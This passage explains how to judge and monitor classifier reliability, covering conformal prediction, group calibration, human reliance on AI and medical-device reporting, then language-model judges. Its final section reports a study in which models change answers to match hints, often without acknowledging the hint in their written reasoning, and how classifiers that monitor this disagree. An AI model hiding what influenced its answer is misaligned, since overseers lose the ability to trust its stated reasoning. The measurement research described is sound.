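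The choice of confidence score also matters, and its effect depends on the data. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify a photograph by matching it to descriptions. One score was the gap between the best and second-best matches, and the other was the strength of the best match alone. The first test used photographs of water and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, with thresholds set so that the models answered about 80% of images.

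Depending on the model, coverage in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage when the score was the gap, and 4 to 6 points below when it was the best match alone. Swapping the background behind a bird changed the gap score, so that score partly measured whether the background suited the bird. Using the best match alone made coverage more even but raised the error rate among answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

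On photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the best-match score was a poor choice because it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and, for one of the models, did little to even out coverage. Sahoo and colleagues also compared it with adding random noise to the gap score. Noise makes abstention more even, because it is applied without regard to group, but less effective at removing errors. For that same model, the noisy gap score was at least as good as the best-match score at both evening out abstention and removing errors. A developer who finds that a new score spreads abstentions more evenly should make the same comparison before adopting it.

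### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a classifier can return a set of possible labels. Conformal prediction is a way to choose these sets so that they contain the true label at a target rate, such as 90%, even if the classifier's own probabilities are poor.

1. Collect n calibration cases with known labels, none of which the classifier trained on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means that the true label surprised the classifier.
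3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a promised rate of 1 − α, take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new case, return every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration photographs and the promised rate is 90%. Then q is the 18th lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. A new photograph with probabilities of 55% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 10% for "ship" gets the set {cat, dog}. One with 90% for "ship" gets {ship}. A hospital could accept the output when the set has one label and send all other cases to a person.

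The guarantee holds because a new case from the same population as the calibration cases is equally likely to take any place among the 20 scores. Its score therefore has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the set includes the true label. This reasoning fails for new cases from a different population.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples and over kinds of case. With only 19 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular cut-off typically differs from 90% by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point with 999 cases. The rate can also differ between easy and hard cases. If nine tenths of cases are easy, and the sets contain the true label for 93% of those but only 63% of the hard ones, the overall rate is still 90%.

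Finally, the guarantee averages over outputs. Suppose 60% of the sets have one label and all the failures are among them. Then about 17% of the single-label sets (10 in 60) are wrong, although the overall failure rate is exactly the promised 10%. A hospital that wants to accept single-label sets without review still has to measure how often those are right.

### Calibration for each class or group

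To get the promised rate for every class, the developer calculates a separate cut-off for each class from that class's calibration cases. This works even though the true class of a new case is unknown, because the method compares each candidate label with that label's own cut-off. In the following invented example, each class makes up a third of the photographs.

| Invented calibration | Ship | Dog | Cat |
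|---|---|---|---|
| Probability needed with one cut-off | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Photographs whose set includes the true label | 98% | 95% | 77% |
| Probability needed with separate cut-offs | 60% | 45% | 8% |
| Photographs whose set includes the true label | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With one cut-off, the sets include the correct label for the promised 90% of photographs overall, but almost a quarter of cat photographs get a set without "cat". Separate cut-offs fix this by including "cat" on very weak evidence. A photograph with probabilities of 75% for "dog", 15% for "ship" and 10% for "cat" gets {dog} with one cut-off and {dog, cat} with separate ones. The classifier is no better at recognising cats, so it can reach 90% for them only by including "cat" in more sets, and more photographs go to a person as a result.

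Separate cut-offs also need more data. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases for each class, which is 9 for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the prediction set must always include that class. The usual ImageNet test set has 50 images per class, which is enough for 95% but not for 99%. Reaching the 1-point precision described above would take about a thousand images per class, or a million in total.

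The rate for each class resembles sensitivity, since the rate for cats applies only to photographs that truly show cats. It doesn't give the chance that a prediction set of {cat} is right, which also depends on how common cats are.

Calibrating separately for each machine or type of patient works in the same way, as long as the user knows which group a case belongs to when it arrives. Groups can overlap, a problem that multicalibration also addresses. Guarantees that cover many groups at once require a correction for the number of groups.

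*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applied related ideas to abstention. It starts from conformal risk control, which chooses a confidence threshold so that the error rate among answered questions stays below a limit. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the calibration questions that the model would answer and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

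With a single threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of easy and hard questions changed. Salem and colleagues instead set thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, from all questions down to groups defined by subject and difficulty. The model tries the most specific group's threshold first and moves to a broader group if it cannot answer. By then it has usually answered the easier questions, so the method calibrates the broader threshold only on the questions that remain.

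On a set of science questions, two of the three language models then stayed within the limit in all 500 trials. The share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. When the researchers removed the split by difficulty, the limit was exceeded in 11% of trials, about as often as with the standard method, so the result depended on having the right groups. On a second set of questions, one of the two successful models answered none.

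Error rates are also hard to bound for small groups. Even if a model makes no errors on 28 calibration questions, the 95% upper limit for its error rate is just over 10%. Salem and colleagues require at least 30 questions per group. If a 5% risk of any limit being wrong is split evenly across five groups, each group needs at least 44 questions without an error to support a 10% limit. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* warns that abstaining based on uncertainty can penalise people for belonging to small subgroups. It proposes using broader groups to decide such cases and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every fixed answer.

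### Rare but severe errors

All these rules rely on frequencies. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that frequencies are not enough, because one serious enough error can defeat a claim that an algorithm is reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sets out this argument and replies to it. Its examples include a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect and then identifies an innocent person, and the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. The rocket's guidance software had worked on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store.

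A cost rule can account for severity by giving some missed cases a higher cost, but it is hard to estimate how often those cases happen. Suppose that a few missed cases in the chest-image example would be emergencies, each as costly as 5,000 checks, and that none of the 8,253 fixed-machine clearances turned out to be one. When no events occur in n cases, the 95% upper limit for their rate is about 3 / n. At that limit, emergencies would cost 3 × 5,000 / 8,253 = 1.8 checks per clearance, so checking every clearance would be cheaper. The hospital would need about 21,000 fixed-machine clearances without an emergency to rule this out. Humphreys is therefore right that a good success rate can be inadequate grounds for relying on an output, though this calculation supports only the practical part of his claim.

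Humphreys's stronger claim is that a severe error undermines the algorithm's standing as a source of knowledge, however rare such errors are. A hospital that adopted this view would have to abandon its rule after the first emergency the classifier missed, even if radiologists missed such cases more often. Durán objects that errors are inevitable and that this standard requires more certainty than any account of knowledge can provide. He also notes that Humphreys doesn't say how to tell a severe error from an ordinary one. Durán leaves that judgement to the relevant experts, so his account doesn't supply a boundary either.

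Durán argues that reliability depends on technical testing, sound scientific methods and open scrutiny by other people, as well as on a success rate. When a severe error occurs, users should find out whether the testing, the methods or the scrutiny failed before deciding whether to abandon the algorithm.

He first asks whether the error was random. If the same error appears again when someone reruns the algorithm independently under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, the error may have been random, and the algorithm can still be considered reliable. This test suits faults such as a corrupted calculation. It helps little with most trained classifiers, because they give the same answer every time they receive the same image, so almost all of their errors would count as systematic. A hospital would learn more from running the classifier on other images of the same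 kind.

Durán's advice for systematic errors depends on their cause. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. If the evidence of reliability was the wrong kind, they should replace it. Durán's example is a network that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy, a figure that no theory of crime supported.

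For a rule based on frequencies, this means suspending it for the affected type of input and keeping it elsewhere. After a missed emergency on the fixed machine, the hospital might check all clearances of images with the same unusual feature. But someone could defend any classifier this way, by declaring it reliable for everything except the cases it got wrong. Durán comes close to this when he describes the prescription-monitoring program NarxCare as reliable for all cases other than that of a woman it flagged as a drug shopper because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. As with a reference class, staff must be able to recognise the affected cases in advance, which they could do for people with pets' prescriptions in their records.

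Durán acknowledges that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm and recommends extra scrutiny for critical ones, such as a flag for drug shopping. A hospital can require a check whenever a mistaken output could cause severe harm, even if that type of output has an excellent record.

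## Getting people to follow the rules and keeping them current

A rule such as "have a radiologist check every cleared portable image" works only if staff follow it and the figures behind it still hold. People often fail to notice for themselves which outputs deserve less trust, and a new machine or a software update can change the figures without anyone realising.

### Whether people adjust to the kind of case

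*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) found that people relied more on a model for unfamiliar inputs, although it performed worse on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, more easily when the boundary is simple and the system errs consistently on one side of it. This favours rules with few conditions, such as a rule that distinguishes two machines rather than twelve combinations of machine, age and position.

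Another approach is to tell people where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested giving users short descriptions of how a model performed on particular subgroups of cases. Users became more accurate in two of three tasks, but not in classifying satellite images. Part of the gain came from users overriding the model where it was known to fail, though this effect varied a lot. The rest came from users relying on the model more often in cases without a warning. When judging reviews, some users knew that the model was probably wrong but not whether to override it. A warning should therefore come with an instruction, such as whom to ask for a check. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) examined a related approach, teaching users such rules before they start work.

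People may not learn the pattern of a system's mistakes just by seeing them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easy or hard tasks. There was some evidence that this changed what people expected of the tool, but it didn't significantly change how much they relied on it. The paper suggests that future experiments give people explicit information about the error pattern.

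Sending doubtful cases to a person also helps less if that person sees the system's suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their agreement was therefore a weak check on the model, multiplying the odds that it was right by only about 1.3.

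*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of AI support on visual puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI support solved 53.5% to 60.5%. People who saw the model's predicted probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations written by a language model. But they also agreed with its correct answers less often (75.8% compared with 84.2%). The differences in recovery between the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Judging by the published statistics, the experiment had only about 80 participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

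Professionals differ in how they respond to AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 7 times out of 30, compared with 19 out of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 either way. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that reading came from an AI instead of a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

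None of these results settles whether reporting accuracy by stratum helps people more than reporting one overall figure. A direct test would give one group the overall figure and another the figures by stratum, but the 2026 experiments tested other kinds of help. Cabrera and colleagues' results favour telling people where a model fails, as long as they can act on the information. Most of the evidence also comes from people outside the professions concerned. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that studies of crowd workers may not reflect realistic decisions.

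A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the rule into its software. *Alert to Action* describes a hospital system that didn't run its sepsis model in the emergency department, because too little information was available when patients arrived. Nurses there used a screening questionnaire for patients with abnormal vital signs. The model gave emergency staff no output, so they didn't have to remember not to rely on it.

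### What a buyer needs to know

To write such a rule, a buyer needs to know the intended use, the software version and threshold, the strata that the developer tested, which patients the testers excluded, and how they decided which answers were correct. The results should include counts, confidence intervals, and predictive values at a stated base rate. The main table for the invented chest-image classifier could look like this.

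| Invented example | Fixed machine | Portable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased images flagged | 405 of 450 (90%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 95% interval | 87% to 92% | 53% to 67% |
| Healthy images cleared | 8,208 of 8,550 (96%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| 95% interval | 95.6% to 96.4% | 77% to 83% |
| PPV at a 5% base rate | 54% | 14% |
| PPV at a 20% base rate | 85% | 43% |
| NPV at a 5% base rate | 99.5% | 97.4% |
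| NPV at a 20% base rate | 97.5% | 88.9% |

If a clinic uses portable machines for healthier patients, 5% of whom have the disease, it can see that about six in seven of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

Published guidelines for researchers call for many of these items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out a minimum list for studies of diagnostic AI. According to the checklist in *AUDIT-AI*, it has 40 items, including 14 new ones and four revised from the 2015 STARD guideline, one of which covers intended use. The older guideline already called for a table of results against the true condition and for confidence intervals, as a completed STARD checklist shows. A researcher could satisfy both with a single table covering all patients. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for prediction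 models, also calls for performance estimates with intervals for key subgroups.

These guidelines apply to research papers, and a product's documentation may contain much less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed recommendations for developers in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model. The recommendations are not binding, and the document was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents.

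The EU's AI Act will make some of this information compulsory once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the expected accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to include accuracy for such groups. Neither mentions predictive values at a stated base rate, so a buyer may have to calculate them.

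This information is often missing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of these, 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups, though not necessarily performance results for them. Only 183 gave a sensitivity. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no radiology product approved in Japan whose documentation gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products (15%) had results by make of scanner. One of these, which detects lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

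Journal articles fill only part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both patient numbers and performance broken down by at least one of age, sex or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor manufacturer-sponsored ones were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

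Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a product could perform on an unreported subgroup. The worst case is that all of its errors fall in that subgroup:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of cases

One widely studied chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. By this formula, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Walston and colleagues use the subgroup's share of all patients in the formula, but the correct figure is its share of the patients with the disease. In the invented example, portable images make up 10% of all images but 31% of the diseased ones. A buyer who knew only the 31% share and the overall sensitivity of 80.8% could conclude that sensitivity on the portable machine was at least 37.5%. The formula would give no useful lower limit with the 10% figure.

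Even good documentation reports how a classifier performed on patients from elsewhere. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that each hospital build a local performance profile, similar to an antibiogram, which is a table of the antibiotics that work against the bacteria found in a particular hospital. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because laboratories test bacteria by standard methods, while the correct reading of a scan may be uncertain or arrive late.

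### Monitoring each stratum

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, tells users to expect a fixed model's performance to decline as equipment, scanning methods and patients change. Many hospitals don't check for this decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% of which monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024.

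To monitor the classifier, staff log its version, the input type and the output for every case. They then determine the true condition for a random sample of cases from each combination of input type and output, such as flags on portable images, and compare the error rate with the rate in the original test.

They should watch the mix of cases separately from the error rates. If portable images rose from 10% to 15% of the total, the invented classifier's overall accuracy would fall from 93.7% to 92.7%, although it performed exactly as before on each machine. The change in overall accuracy between two periods splits into two parts:

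change = Σ (new P(g) − old P(g)) × old accuracy in g + Σ new P(g) × (new accuracy in g − old accuracy in g)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within strata. Here the first is −1.0 point and the second is zero.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while one stratum gets worse. If a software update removes 40 false alarms on the fixed machine but causes 40 more missed cases on the portable one, the total number of errors across the same 10,000 images doesn't change.

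| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Flags that are correct, all images | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| Accuracy, fixed machine | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy, portable machine | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Diseased portable images flagged | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Portable clearances that are wrong | 80 of 720 (11.1%) | 120 of 760 (15.8%) |

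The classifier now misses most of the sick patients examined with the portable machine. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy and the share of flags that were correct would not notice.

Monitoring the mix of inputs doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can be quick. A Mayo Clinic team that runs 17 in-house radiology programs receives an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also noticed that the weekly number of images reaching two programs had dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the images, so the software no longer sent them to the program.

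After a model update, the hospital can test the new version on stored images with known answers from every stratum. A new machine may produce different images, so the hospital has to collect new ones from it for the test. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* gives a reason for doing so. A supplier may want thousands of cases to adjust a threshold. In the breast-screening study by Warren and colleagues, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose a threshold that suited the centre's recall rate, and planned to do the same at any British centre that adopted the program.

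Updates can also arrive without a new review by the regulator. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which manufacturers describe future changes to a model. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to announce every new version.

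### When staff check only the flags

Hospitals usually verify a classifier's flags much more often than its clearances, because a flag leads to further tests. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore misleading when calculated only from cases with a confirmed diagnosis, a problem called verification bias.

Suppose staff at the invented hospital check all 280 flags on portable images and find that 120 are correct and 160 are false alarms. They check only 40 of the 720 clearances, those where a doctor had doubts, and find disease in 20. Among the checked cases, the classifier flagged 120 of 140 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 86%, and cleared only 20 of 180 healthy ones, a specificity of 11%. Across all the portable images, its true sensitivity is 60% and its true specificity is 80%.

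Scaling up the 40 clearances would overestimate the number of missed cases. Half of the 40 were wrong, which would imply 360 missed cases among all 720 clearances, but there were 80. The doctors had chosen patients who seemed ill, so those patients don't represent the rest.

A random sample of clearances solves this problem. If staff check 180 of the 720 at random, they should find about 20 missed cases. Each sampled clearance stands for four, so

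estimated missed cases = 720 × 20 / 180 = 80

This gives the correct sensitivity of 120 / (120 + 80) = 60%, and the same method gives the correct specificity. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 20 missed cases. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 7% to 17%, so sensitivity could range from about 50% to 70%.

Under the cost rules in the invented example, staff already check every flag and every portable clearance, so they need to sample only the 8,253 clearances from the fixed machine. If they check 500 at random and find three missed cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.2% to 1.7%. The whole interval is below 2%, the rate at which checking all of them would become worthwhile. The people checking the sample shouldn't know that the classifier cleared the images, because knowing could influence their reading.

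The problem is greatest when nobody else looks at the cleared cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers programs that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits, which look at disagreements between readers, would no longer be possible, so the paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

Even when several readers agree, a sample of the cases they agree on still needs checking. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that look for bleeding in the head on 3,902 scans. Experts reviewed the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or program had called positive, and confirmed bleeding in 176. They didn't review the other 3,517, which the radiologists and all three programs had called negative. If one in 200 of those showed bleeding, there would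 be about 18 more cases, and a program that had found 160 of the 176 would have a sensitivity of 82% instead of 91%. That many shared misses may be unlikely, but finding no bleeding in a random sample of 300 of the unreviewed scans would put the upper limit on the rate of missed cases among them at about 1%.

### When monitoring changes how a system is used

One of the Mayo Clinic's programs outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT scans, and specialists correct the outlines before making three-dimensional images. In 2024 the program increasingly failed to produce any output, although the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. When it failed, the specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to draw the arteries from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to correct an outline. They reported failures one by one, but every case looked different and nobody could see a pattern.

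At the annual review, Cook and colleagues split the failures by type of scanner. Many came from new photon-counting scanners, which the program's training data hadn't included, but the program worked on some images from those scanners. The team split the failures further and found that the cause was large images and thin slices, both common on the new scanners. They changed the software to stop sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This also prevented delays, because the program often ran for over an hour on a large image before failing. Meanwhile, the team worked on a new model for both kinds of scanner.

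If the team had excluded every image from the new scanners, it would have lost some that the program could process. The case is only partly comparable to the chest-image example, because the program gave no answer instead of a wrong one. People waiting for an output notice when it is missing, but a wrong clearance can go unnoticed.

Police use of face recognition shows that test results by group don't always lead to lasting changes. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Cognitec program says that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the police database. According to Liberty Investigates, police chiefs raised the match threshold to reduce bias after learning of the problem in September 2024, but police forces opposed the change and the chiefs dropped it a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced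 a possible match from 56% to 14%. Those figures include false matches, so they don't show how many correct matches were lost.

The Home Office says it has since bought a replacement, and that officers must visually check every possible match in the meantime. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors found weaknesses in that safeguard. Investigators didn't always look for supporting evidence before acting on a match. In a survey of 779 users of the police database, nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

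Essex Police stopped using live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, after identifying risks of inaccuracy and bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* says it is unclear exactly what prompted the decision. A later Cambridge University study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people on the list than people from other groups. Another later report, by the National Physical Laboratory, found that the system correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but this gap wasn't statistically significant.

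The two tests also gave different results for how well the system worked overall. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 89% of listed people in the laboratory's evaluation. In the Cambridge experiment, which used paid actors and the force's own threshold, it correctly identified 50.7%.

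## Applying the steps to language models that grade answers

Developers test language models on thousands of written requests, too many for people to grade by hand, so they often use a second language model to grade the answers. This second model, called a judge, receives the request, one or two answers and a criterion, and returns a verdict such as "correct", "unsafe" or "A is better than B". The judge is therefore a classifier, and its reliability may vary with the kind of request or the verdict it gives.

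### How a judge's mistakes enter a score

A tested model's score is usually the share of its answers that the judge accepts. If θ is the share that are really correct, then

score = θ × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − θ) × share of wrong answers accepted

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. This judge overstates accuracy for models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates it for models that are right more often. It also shrinks the 40-point gap between the two models to 24 points.

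Real judges can have a larger gap between their accuracy on valid and invalid answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Such a judge would mark at least 85% of a model's feedback as valid when only half of it was.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether judges notice human-rights violations in answers, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also stopped it from judging many answers, a disproportionate number of which contained violations. Leaving these answers out would make the tested model look safer than it is.

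### Splitting the test by kind of request

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested one version of Qwen3.5-35B as a judge on 485 requests from RewardBench 2, a public collection with a preferred answer and rejected ones for each request. The judge compared the preferred answer with a rejected one in both orders. It also compared the preferred answer with an exact copy, where the right verdict is a tie.

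They tested the judge with a neutral prompt to choose the better answer and a strict prompt to call a tie unless one answer was materially better. To pass, the judge had to choose the preferred answer at least 75% of the time, after allowing for chance, and show a preference between identical answers less than 5% of the time. It passed both tests with both prompts, and never showed a preference between identical answers. The results for one of the six kinds of request were very different.

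| Verdicts that chose the preferred answer | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 485 requests | 836 of 970 (86.2%) | 773 of 970 (79.7%) |
| Precise instruction following (77 requests) | 91 of 154 (59.1%) | 58 of 154 (37.7%) |
| The other 408 requests | 745 of 816 (91.3%) | 715 of 816 (87.6%) |

Precise instruction following covers requests with exact requirements, such as a word limit. These requests made up only 16% of the test, so poor results on them had little effect on the total.

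Usami and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the subsets. The two verdicts on each request are related, so it is cautious to count them as one observation. With 77 observations, the 95% interval is about 28% to 49% for the strict prompt and 48% to 69% for the neutral one. Both intervals lie below 75%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though this was the worst of six subsets.

Ties count as misses, so the 37.7% doesn't mean that the judge usually chose the wrong answer. Usami and colleagues don't report how many of the 96 misses in this subset were ties. In a smaller test with another judge, Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts and cut wrong choices from 35 to 16. If a person reviews every tie, the strict prompt might be better, since a tie then works as an abstention.

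Splitting results by type of input can also show that an overall figure understates a judge's reliability. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B preferred one of two identical answers in 80 of 120 comparisons. In all 80, the answers were blank. The model called a tie in all 40 comparisons of ordinary text. A developer who removes blank answers before judging would avoid the problem.

The best judge also depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges, plus two from other developers for reference, on four collections of answers. A different judge came first on each of the three collections that involved choosing between two answers. The largest Qwen3 judge was far more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar, a collection designed to mislead judges (67.8% against 46.3%), but no better on PandaLM, which covers a broad range of requests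 (76.9% against 77.9%).

### When two classifiers disagree

Without trusted labels, researchers often check a classifier by comparing it with another one. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) does this for classifiers that check whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. Twelve models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to match the hint. The classifiers were supposed to label the reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint.

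One classifier searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as a mention of the professor who had suggested an answer, and had three language models vote on the remaining cases. The other was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares their labels for sycophancy hints, which appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, and grader hints, which refer to how the answer will be marked.

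| Labels | Sycophancy hints | Grader hints |
|---|---|---|
| Both "faithful" | 1,095 | 1,968 |
| Only the pattern-and-vote classifier "faithful" | 883 | 313 |
| Only Claude "faithful" | 2 | 230 |
| Both "unfaithful" | 54 | 318 |
| Agreement | 56.5% | 80.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 53.7% | 67.0% |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Two classifiers that both say "faithful" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

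kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the sycophancy hints, the first classifier labelled 97.2% of cases faithful and Claude labelled 53.9% faithful, so chance agreement is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 53.7%. The two agreed on 56.5% of cases, so kappa is (56.5 − 53.7) / (100 − 53.7) = 0.06.

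Like accuracy, kappa depends on how common each label is. For a third kind of hint, which Young calls unethical, the classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases, slightly more than for grader hints, but kappa was only 0.35 because chance agreement was higher, at 72.5%.

Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because two classifiers can make the same mistake. When they give opposite labels, only one can be right. The classifiers disagreed on 885 of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, so by any single definition of "faithful", at least one of them was wrong on at least 443 of the 2,034 (22%). Young had no human labels to show which one.

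The main problem may be that the two classifiers use different definitions. A model might write that a professor suggested B, then work through the question and also arrive at B. The pattern search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Claude looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. Young considers both definitions defensible. The choice affects which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve by one classifier and seventh by the other.

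### Correcting a measured failure rate

When some answers have trusted labels, an evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should adjust a system's reported quality for a known miss rate, not just report the miss rate beside it.

Suppose a judge flags unsafe answers. Its true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers it flags. The evaluator has to estimate the two separately, because the judge's accuracy doesn't determine them. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that never flags anything is 90% accurate and gives a failure rate of 0%. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% is also 90% accurate but gives a failure rate of 18%.

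The observed rate is θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR, where θ is now the true failure rate. Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges.

In another invented example, people label 1,000 answers from short conversations and 1,000 from long ones, all written by an old model. In each group, 200 answers are unsafe. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on short conversations, and a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10% on long ones. Pooling the two groups gives a TPR of 280 / 400 = 70% and an FPR of 120 / 1,600 = 7.5%. The developer then releases a new model and has the judge check 5,000 of its answers from each kind of conversation.

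| Invented new model | Short | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 420 (8.4%) | 1,220 (24.4%) | 1,640 (16.4%) |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 1.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Corrected by stratum | 4.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| True failure rate | 4.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% |

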